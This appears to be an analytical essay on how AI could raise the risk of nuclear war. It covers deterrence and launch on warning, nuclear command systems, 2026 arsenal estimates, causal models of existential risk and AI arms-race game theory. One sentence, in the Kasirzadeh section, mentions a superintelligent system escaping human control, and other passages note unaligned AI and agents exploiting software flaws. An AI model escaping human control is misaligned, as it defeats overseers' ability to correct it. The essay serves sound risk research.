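# AI as a risk factor for nuclear war and geopolitical instability

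## Existential risk, nuclear deterrence and nuclear command: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the likelihood of nuclear war, one of the oldest recognised threats to human civilisation. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned in the 1950s that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. Nine states now have such weapons, and armed forces use AI, or plan to, for analysing intelligence, searching computer networks for weaknesses and watching for missile launches. An AI system could make war more likely without launching a weapon itself, for example by misleading a leader in a crisis or by making one side fear that the other can now find and destroy its missiles. Research on these dangers takes most of its vocabulary from two older fields, the study of risks to humanity as a whole and the theory of nuclear deterrence.

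### Existential risks and risk factors

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's ...", from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Extinction is the clearest example. A permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny would also qualify, because people would survive but could no longer reach the futures they might have had.

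A war could kill tens of millions of people and still not be existential in Ord's sense if the survivors rebuilt. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets a much lower threshold for a "global catastrophe", which requires at least one million deaths within several years, across several regions of the world. Experts disagree about whether even a large nuclear war would be existential in Ord's sense, and any estimate of the risk that AI adds depends on the answer.

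Ord also defines an existential risk factor as a situation or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens our ability to respond to one, though it may not be an existential risk itself. War between great powers is the usual example. Even if such a war did not threaten humanity's future directly, it could push the countries involved towards using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or towards funding new and more dangerous ones.

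Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 5% if the great powers go to war and 2% if they do not. With a 20% chance of war, the overall risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%. If the chance of war rises to 30%, the overall risk becomes 2.9%. Whatever made war more likely has added 0.3 percentage points of existential risk, even if it never harmed anyone directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI systems could increase existential risk in this indirect way.

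People usually sort the dangers of a technology into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a fault or oversight makes the system behave in a harmful way that nobody intended, as when warning software reports a missile that does not exist. In misuse, somebody uses the system to do harm on purpose, such as by breaking into a military network. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, added structural risk, which arises when a technology "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". For example, two rivals might both acquire software that finds hidden missile launchers in satellite images. Even if the software worked as intended and nobody abused it, each government would have to worry that its missiles were easy targets.

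The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better testing reduces accidents and tighter access controls reduce misuse, but neither would help the two rivals with excellent software. In practice the categories overlap, since a government that feels it is falling behind may deploy a system before engineers have tested it properly.

### How deterrence works, and how it can fail

Two imaginary states, A and B, can illustrate deterrence. Each has 100 nuclear missiles in underground silos, with two warheads on each missile, and neither can shoot down incoming missiles. A deters B by threatening to respond to any attack with nuclear weapons, so that B would lose far more than it could gain. This only works if B believes the threat, so A needs a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The number of missiles A owns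 matters less for this capability than the number that would survive the attack.

The gap between those numbers can be large. Suppose B attacks A's silos rather than its cities. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system a counterforce attack. If each warhead has an independent 80% chance of destroying a silo, a silo targeted by two warheads has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of surviving. B has enough warheads to aim two at every silo, so A can expect about four missiles to survive. Because the two forces are equal, A could do the same damage to B by firing first.

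If A now moves 20 of its missiles to submarines that B cannot find, at least those 20 will survive whatever happens to the silos, and B no longer gains by attacking. This is why states hide nuclear missiles at sea or on mobile launchers, and why a technology for finding them would matter so much.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It depends on how much damage a first strike would spare the attacker. Let F be the damage A would suffer if it struck first and B retaliated with its surviving weapons, and let S be the damage A would suffer if B struck first. If A puts the chance of an attack by B at p, then, counting only expected damage to itself, A does better to strike when p × S is greater than F. If most of each side's forces would survive a first strike, F is nearly as large as S, and A would have to be almost certain of an attack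 before striking first was the better choice. But if A could cut the damage to a tenth of S by destroying most of B's missiles, a probability just over 10% would be enough. B can make the same calculation and knows that A can too, which gives B more reason to fear an attack.

No leader decides by such a formula, and it leaves out every moral and political reason not to start a nuclear war. But it shows how a change in technology can make a crisis more dangerous even if neither government's intentions change.

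If A has no submarines, it can still protect its force by launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before B's warheads land. B then has less to gain from attacking, because its warheads would hit empty silos. But A must rely on its sensors. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, so A has to decide in less time than that, before any explosion confirms the attack, and it cannot call its missiles back if the alarm is false.

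China appears to be moving towards launch on warning. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that China for decades kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Since 2022 the US Department of Defense has assessed that China is adopting a posture close to launch on warning. By the department's account, China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. The purpose seems to be a stronger second-strike capability. These assessments come from an adversary and deserve some caution. In November 2025 China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it would break if it launched on a false warning.

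### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides what to do and sends orders to its nuclear forces. It includes the satellites and radars that look for missiles, the officers who judge what those sensors report, the leader with authority to order a launch, and the links that carry the order to a bomber base or a submarine at sea. An NC3 system has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must fire when the leader gives a valid order, even if an attack has just destroyed the capital, and they must never fire otherwise. Letting more people give the order makes retaliation more certain but also creates more ways for a launch to happen by mistake.

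### Three kinds of AI

Maas and colleagues describe military AI as a broad family of techniques, with uses that range from supply planning to cyber defence and missile warning. Three kinds of system matter most for nuclear risk, and they fail in different ways.

A classifier sorts data from a sensor into categories. It might label an infrared satellite image as a missile launch, a forest fire or sunlight on a cloud. Engineers train it on examples whose correct labels they know. The classifier then gives each new image a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score that triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms.

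A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions, analyse documents and, when given tools, carry out tasks. An officer could ask one to summarise a day's intelligence reports, judge what an opponent intends or suggest responses. These are forms of decision support, in which software informs a decision that a person makes. A language model's mistakes can be hard to spot because a wrong assessment may read as smoothly as a right one.

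An AI agent takes actions itself. It is often a language model with access to software tools. It works in a loop, inspecting a computer system, choosing a step, carrying it out and using the result to choose the next. A person may approve each step or none. An agent could find weaknesses in a network and either repair them or exploit them to break in. This matters to nuclear planners even if they never use agents, because warning data and orders travel over networks.

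Governments keep secret how much AI their NC3 systems already use. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many of these systems, and that the working assumption is that it mainly does supporting jobs such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring of forces. This would leave it little part in targeting, launch authority or advice during a crisis. The assumption is plausible, and it agrees with the 2023 observation by Maas and colleagues that militaries were pursuing the easy gains in logistics and maintenance first. But secrecy makes it hard to check, and AI has changed a great deal since 2023.

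Using AI within NC3 is different from letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the ChinaTalk conversation *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on both subjects, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to bring large benefits to early warning and detection, but wants the president to keep the decision to use the weapons. This distinction is clear enough in principle, but it becomes harder to maintain when a president has a few minutes to decide and most of what he knows about the attack has passed through software.

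### The world's arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, meaning the armed forces could use them immediately or after some preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Deployed, 2026 | Stockpile, 2025 | Stockpile, 2026 | Total with retired warheads, 2026 |
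|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

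The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. Stockpiles, which exclude warheads awaiting dismantlement, grew by 131 in a year. Russia accounts for 91 of these, largely because of a new estimate of how many shorter-range weapons it has. The growth is clearer in China, India and North Korea. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

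China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other state, according to SIPRI's yearbook press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The number of missiles in its three new silo fields is less certain. The press release puts it in the hundreds, while Kristensen and Korda cite a US figure of more than 100 and find no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. If China reached 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have about a quarter of the present US or Russian stockpile.

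Other states are also expanding their arsenals or plan to. North Korea has enough fissile material for at least 30 more warheads. The United Kingdom has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026. Neither the United Kingdom nor France now publishes the size of its arsenal. Russia and the United States are replacing nearly every part of their forces, and both face long delays. The American programme includes NC3, so the United States must decide what a new command system should contain just as AI becomes widely available.

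### What remains after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and extended in 2021, capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and provided for on-site inspections, as the news site VietNamNet recounts in *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. SIPRI's deployed totals are higher, partly because they include bombs stored at bomber bases and, for the United States, shorter-range bombs in Europe. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No agreement now limits the size of either arsenal, and the public no longer gets the official figures the treaty produced.

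President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for a time if Washington did the same. Moscow says it received no answer, while the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, in *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, reports that President Donald Trump rejected the offer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, explains that Washington does not want to restrict itself while China builds up, and will accept new limits only if China joins. China refuses, and points to its much smaller arsenal. The need to protect its second-strike capability gives it another reason to refuse. A small force survives partly because the enemy does not know where it is, and as Portal Obronny explains, the openness that verification requires would give an opponent targeting data.

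Some older agreements between Washington and Moscow survive, including a 1971 accord on reducing the risk of nuclear war and an arrangement under which each side notifies the other before launching certain missiles. Both countries also run risk reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that the US alert was not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. These measures help prevent misunderstandings but do not limit weapons. China has a launch notification agreement with Russia and almost no comparable arrangements with the United States, although it chose to give notice of its long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

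The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on arms limits. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022. Portal Obronny notes that talks among those five, under way since 2010, have yet to produce measurable results in arms control.

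## The argument that existing AI is an existential risk factor

Researchers who study existential risk from AI have mostly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system at least as capable as people at most mental work. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at one in ten over the next century. Other researchers study the harm AI does now, such as spreading disinformation, but rarely ask whether it could contribute to such a catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen try to connect the two subjects, arguing that AI can worsen recognised dangers, including nuclear war, and so raise existential risk long before anyone builds AGI.

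The argument covers only AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building and deploying. It has three stages: the effects of AI on society, two general weaknesses those effects can produce, and six sources of existential risk.

### What AI changes

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a widespread belief that the US and China are in an AI race could be dangerous in itself, whether or not Chinese leadership would be a bad thing. China published a plan in 2017 for becoming a leading power in AI, and in 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its final report that America was at risk of losing its technological lead. Belief in a race would discourage cooperation, encourage developers to skip safety work and push governments to fund lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. They think the coming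 decades might bring an "AI cold war dynamic", with a higher chance of armed conflict.

AI also changes the balance of power between states and corporations. In February 2021, when Australia proposed to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides later reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had yearly revenue of $183 billion, which would have made it the world's 54th largest economy. This comparison exaggerates the company's size because revenue, unlike gross domestic product, includes the cost of what a firm buys from others. The Australian dispute is better evidence of the pressure such companies can put on a government.

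AI changes the relationship between states and citizens mainly through surveillance. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2019 that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had understood. The buyers included advanced democracies. In the United States, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 police and fire departments. At the extreme, a government that could watch everyone might become impossible to remove, and a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

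Search engines and social media use AI to choose what each person sees. Companies tune these systems to keep users on the site, which favours posts that make users angry. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's news feed to gather large groups of like-minded Americans and then gradually prepared them to accept disinformation. Convincing fakes also help liars, since a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake.

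Cybersecurity is the last of the five effects. Attackers can use AI to tailor attacks to a particular target, and can corrupt the data that defensive systems learn from. Defenders can use AI to monitor networks and spot intruders. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen find the arguments that AI favours the attacker persuasive, but acknowledge that experts dispute this.

### How the effects lead to catastrophe

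Some of these effects would weaken a society's response to any large danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put two such general risk factors in the middle of their causal graph. The first is diverted resources, since governments absorbed in an arms race have less money and attention for preventing pandemics, much as COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. The second is compromised political decision-making, since a polarised legislature struggles to pass laws and companies with strong lobbying power can block them.

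The graph ends with six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters (such as asteroid impacts), unaligned AGI and a stable repressive regime. The table shows how the five effects connect to them.

| Effect of AI | Sources of risk it affects directly | General risk factor it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | Nuclear, biological, unaligned AGI | Diverted resources |
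| Relations between states and corporations | None | Compromised political decision-making |
| Relations between states and citizens | Stable repressive regime | None |
| Social media and recommender systems | Biological, environmental | Compromised political decision-making |
| Cybersecurity | None; it acts through relations between states | None |

AI also affects biological and environmental risk directly, because someone could use it to design a dangerous pathogen and training large models produces carbon emissions. Social media affects both risks because the public's behaviour matters in each case. For example, a quarantine or vaccination campaign fails if enough people believe it is a plot.

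The path to nuclear war starts when AI makes two nuclear-armed states more suspicious of each other and their competition becomes military. A crisis follows, and one side uses nuclear weapons. Smoke from burning cities blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, and the famine leads to extinction or to a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

This chain could break at any point. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades without fighting each other directly, and a war between nuclear powers could end before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Researchers also dispute the last step. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that even a limited nuclear war could put two billion people at risk of starvation, but they note that some researchers question the climate models. They also cite analyses in which humanity survives a nuclear war that kills more than 90%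 of the population. Other researchers reply that the survivors might still face a slow decline, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss nuclear weapons in only one paragraph. Besides rivalry, they mention that a state might be more willing to strike first if it could better protect its own intelligence or see more of its opponent's. They refer readers mainly to a three-volume SIPRI report on AI and nuclear risk for further discussion. Their graph therefore has no link for an AI system that mistakes a cloud for a missile or gives a president bad advice, though these may be the first dangers people think of when they hear of AI and nuclear weapons together.

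### What the ranking is worth

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank the effects, though they describe any such conclusion as "speculative at best". They consider relations between states particularly important because these affect five of the six sources of risk, through an arms race or the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Surveillance seems less of a concern to them because it affects only one source. They do not rank cybersecurity separately because they treat it as part of relations between states.

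The ranking is even weaker than this caveat suggests. Relations between states have direct links to only three sources. The count of five presumably includes natural and environmental risks, which governments would neglect if an arms race took up their resources. If such indirect links count, social media affects at least as many sources as relations between states do, because poor political decisions weaken the response to every kind of danger.

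The number of links also depends on how the paper divides up the risks. If it had split nuclear war into deliberate and accidental war, relations between states would have gained a link even though nothing in the world had changed. The number of links also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose rivalry between states adds 0.01 percentage points of risk through each of five sources, while surveillance adds 0.5 points through one. Surveillance then adds ten times as much risk in total, despite having the fewest links.

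A better reason to study relations between states first, at least for nuclear risk, is that only states have nuclear weapons, and whether they use them depends heavily on what they fear from one another.

### A formal test for a risk factor

One can write the idea of a risk factor as an inequality. Let C be an existential catastrophe this century, and let F be an effect of AI, such as greater hostility between the United States and China. F is a risk factor if

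P(C | F) > P(C | no F), other things equal.

The left side is the probability of a catastrophe if F occurs, and the right side is the probability if it does not. The test covers both parts of Ord's definition, because anything that weakens the response to a danger also makes a catastrophe more likely.

The condition "other things equal" is essential because governments may spend more on military AI when they already expect a war. Years of high spending would then be more dangerous than other years even if AI had no influence. A fair test would compare two worlds that differ only in F and in whatever F causes. Nobody can observe both worlds, and there are no past cases to count because no existential catastrophe has happened.

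This is why evidence that AI does harm is not enough to show that it is an existential risk factor. Suppose F can lead to a catastrophe only by increasing hostility, and hostility only by causing a great-power war. The added risk is then the product of three numbers:

P(C | F) − P(C | no F) = a × b × c

Here a is how much AI raises the probability of severe hostility, b is how much severe hostility raises the probability of war, and c is how much war raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a is 20 percentage points, b is 10 points and c is 3 points. The added existential risk is then 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, which is small even though AI has made severe hostility much more likely. If b or c were zero, the added risk would be zero.

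Nearly all the evidence that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present concerns the first stage. They show that AI surveillance has spread, that disinformation campaigns have exploited social media, and that American officials fear losing their lead. These findings are good reasons to think that AI has large social effects, but they are little help in estimating how often such effects lead to war, or how often war would lead to an existential catastrophe.

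An effect can also be a risk factor without doing visible harm. Software that finds hidden missile launchers, for example, might injure nobody for decades, so a list of AI's known harms would leave it out.

### Benefits and trivial risk factors

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of the benefits of AI. They accept that it could help people plan and coordinate responses to existential risks, but they do not try to estimate the net effect, so their argument does not establish that AI increases existential risk overall. Suppose AI adds 0.06 percentage points of risk by making states more hostile and removes 0.1 points by helping officers recognise false alarms. Hostility caused by AI would still be a risk factor, but AI would lower the total risk.

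This objection doesn't refute their main claim, because the claim is modest. They say that there are causal pathways from present AI to existential catastrophe, and they make a reasonable case that none of the steps is far-fetched. Their argument doesn't show that AI increases existential risk overall.

A harder problem is that the definition sets no minimum for the increase in risk, so almost anything can qualify, and calling AI a risk factor does little to distinguish it. A drought, a trade dispute or the election of a belligerent president would all count if they made nuclear war even slightly more likely, and radio and the railways probably would too.

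Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen partly answer this by arguing, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an existential catastrophe would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability has enormous expected value. But the same reasoning applies to the drought and the trade dispute, so it isn't a reason to work on AI first. It is also often hard to tell whether a tiny effect raises or lowers the risk. The case for giving AI special attention depends on how large its effect is and whether governments or companies can do anything about it.

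### Vulnerability, weapons and accumulated damage

The 2022 paper is part of a wider shift away from treating existential risks as single dramatic events. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas made an early case for this in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), which distinguishes hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. In a nuclear war, for example, the hazards would be the explosions and smoke. A country with no food reserves would be more vulnerable to the famine that followed, and the people who depended on the failed harvests would be exposed to it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that Liu and his co-authors wanted researchers to consider more kinds of paths to catastrophe, and gave examples in which narrow AI, built for limited tasks, could be enough to cause one. On this view, AI could increase existential risk without making a war more likely, by leaving societies less able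 to cope with one.

Maas and colleagues instead ask whether military AI could reach their threshold of a million deaths. They begin with swarms of small armed drones that choose their own targets. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has suggested that such drones could cost as little as $100 each. If half of them succeeded and delivery doubled the price, an attack that caused 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. At that rate, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, which a large state could easily afford.

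Obtaining and delivering enough drones would be harder than paying for them. In 2019, the defence information company Janes estimated that armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Manufacturers sold around five million consumer drones in 2020, so a government that took over commercial production might get much closer to the number needed. Maas and colleagues still think that a catastrophe on this scale is unlikely in the near term. The Janes forecast predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and is a poor guide to current production, so this part of their case has probably weakened.

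Their reason for rating the nuclear link higher, which does not depend on drone production, is that states already have large numbers of nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. The US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. AI could cause a catastrophe without making these weapons any more destructive, just by making somebody more likely to use them.

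Maas and colleagues describe six ways this could happen:

- A state could let AI authorise launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide.
- AI could fail in systems on which nuclear forces depend, such as the electricity grid.
- False or confusing information produced with AI could mislead leaders.
- Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command networks.
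- AI could make a state's nuclear forces easier to find, or a race could lead governments to deploy unsafe systems.

Only the last of these has much in common with the rivalry in the 2022 graph. The difference is clearest for cyberattacks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat them as dangerous because they damage relations between states. Maas and colleagues also consider catalytic escalation, in which a third party starts a war between two states by interfering with the nuclear command system of one of them. This could happen even if the two states had fairly good relations beforehand. The graph would need a direct link from cybersecurity to nuclear weapons to include this possibility.

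*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the idea of gradual damage furthest. It contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is a sudden event such as a superintelligent system escaping human control, with the accumulative hypothesis, in which a long series of less severe disruptions wears down a society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

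Her illustration is set in 2035. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to tell what is real, and criminals use AI to break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens constantly, people no longer trust institutions, and automated trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but this one has already lost much of its ability to respond.

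Kasirzadeh adds two ideas that the 2022 graph lacks. The first is that AI's effects reinforce one another, whereas in the graph influence runs only from AI to catastrophe. For instance, a cyberattack might lead a government to expand surveillance, which might reduce public trust and make disinformation more effective. The second is that the combined social damage could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without a familiar source such as nuclear war.

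Nuclear war does not fit neatly into either hypothesis, because the war itself could begin and end within a day, while the mistrust and weakened safeguards that led to it might have accumulated over many years.

The accumulative hypothesis is difficult to test. It depends on a threshold beyond which a society cannot recover, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating that threshold to other work. She also says researchers still need models of the feedback and ways to check them against historical data. Until they have these, almost any collection of social problems could look like the start of a collapse. Societies have recovered from severe shocks, including two world wars, so the hypothesis needs an account of why damage from AI would last longer.

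Later work has organized these pathways but not measured them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps a step-by-step path for each of six risks. In the geopolitical one, an AI race raises tension, which leads to a catastrophic war. Chin classifies this risk as second-order, because the harm comes from how states react to AI, and as non-linear, because a small incident could have disproportionately large consequences.

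Chin's proposed remedies mainly concern relations between states rather than AI development. His geopolitical path is vague about its most important step, the event that sets off the war. It allows for any event, while most of his other paths name a specific one, such as the release of a biological agent. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, although Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had called for numerical estimates three years earlier, and he gives only one scenario for each risk.

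### Which premises of 2022 have changed

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented their paper in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their main examples of existing AI are recommender systems and facial recognition, but their definition now also covers language models and agents that carry out tasks on computer networks. The first box in the graph therefore includes much more capable technology than when they drew it, and several of their assumptions should be re-examined.

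Rivalry over AI has become more explicit. In 2022, an AI cold war was discussed as a possibility. Chin records that by 2025 President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was saying that "the United States must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. This confirms that an influential official thinks in terms of a race, but not that the race has made war more likely.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called the use of AI to design pathogens "admittedly speculative", but it is less speculative now. Chin describes conflicting findings. One review found no good evidence that public language models significantly increased the risk, while another study found that recent models could give significant guidance to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The risk seemed clearer when people combined language models with specialised biological design tools. Models have improved since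 then, so these findings may understate the present danger. This also affects the ranking, because the link from AI to biological weapons does not depend on relations between states, and rivalry explains a smaller share of the total risk as that link grows stronger.

They also thought it unlikely that an arms race involving a private company could lead directly to armed conflict. This still seems right if "armed conflict" means a war between a state and a company. But a government can come to depend on a company for military AI without any race between them, and that dependence could affect how the government acts in a crisis.

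The discussion of cybersecurity is the most outdated part of the argument. In 2023 Maas and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. Two years later Chin cited an experiment in which teams of language-model agents exploited software flaws that had no fix yet, at least when the researchers described the flaw to them. Agents have become considerably more capable since. Nuclear command systems have defences that ordinary software lacks, so success in such tests does not mean an agent could break into one. But the assumption behind the 2022 graph, that AI-assisted hacking matters only because it makes states more hostile to each other, is no longer reasonable.

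## How an AI race between states raises the chance of war

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect rivalry between states to nuclear war but say little about how the rivalry would lead to war. An AI race could make each government more afraid of its rival, or push both to deploy AI before testing it properly. It could also give a state that expects to fall behind a reason to attack while it still can. Each of these effects might occur without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

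### Why AI makes rivals more afraid

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond in kind, even if neither government wants a war. For example, state A might train an AI system to find flaws in its own military networks. State B knows that the same system could find flaws in B's networks, so it builds one too, and A now has more to fear than before.

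The problem is worse when neither side can tell how strong the other is. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) contrasts AI with ships, tanks and warheads, which an intelligence agency can count and compare. An agency can estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but this is a poor guide to what the models inside them can do. Experts disagree about whether benchmarks measure a model's abilities, and a model that scores well on a test may not perform well on a battlefield. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also describes existing assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong.

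A government may also attribute the work of a rival country's private companies to that country's government. AlphaGo, a program from the company now called Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that Chinese military researchers saw this as an extension of American state power.

This kind of uncertainty can cause a war even if both governments would prefer a settlement. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. If both put A's chance of winning at 60%, A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These add up to 0.8, less than the territory's value of 1, so A and B can divide it in a way that leaves both better off than war. But if each believes its own AI gives it a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from fighting, and no division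 can give both that much. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could produce such mutual overconfidence, particularly if one side does not know that hackers have compromised its forces.

Belief in a winner-takes-all race adds to the fear by making even a small gap seem intolerable. AI Frontiers compares AI with the battleship race before the First World War. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 to Germany's 17, yet Germany fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has likewise deterred the United States with about a sixth as many warheads. But leaders appear to equate falling behind in AI with losing all control over their future, and they may also fear that a rival's lead would be permanent. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which was better than Americans had expected, US commentators called it a "Sputnik moment".

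The comparison is useful but doesn't show that countable weapons are safe. Both navies could count each other's battleships, and the essay says their race still contributed to the war. Americans in the 1950s also wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles (the "missile gap"), although missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities. The essay's evidence about AI is mainly what leaders and commentators say, which is a weak guide to what they would do in a crisis. The DeepSeek episode also suggests that a country that is behind can catch up.

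Misjudging what a new weapon does can matter as much as misjudging how many a rival has. Before 1914, many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when in fact they favoured the defender. This mistake encouraged them to mobilise quickly. According to AI Frontiers, there is a similar belief today that AI favours whoever strikes first. If leaders on both sides believe this, a crisis becomes more dangerous whether or not they are right. The fear that AI could find hidden nuclear forces also makes a crisis more dangerous, even if it is unfounded.

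### Why racing makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can be a company or a country. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- µ is the importance of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
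- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, so e is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead.

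Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, so the gain and the loss must be equal. This gives

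s = µ/(en), or total safety if µ is at least en.

With two teams and both µ and e set to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but five teams still face a 60% risk. In this model, caution falls as the number of rivals and their hostility increase, even though every team wants to avoid a disaster. The percentages illustrate this pattern and aren't forecasts.

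The result changes if all teams know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and s the leader's safety level. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning this way would be worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If e = 1 and the leader is 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for two teams with µ = 1 is 67%, compared with 50% when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

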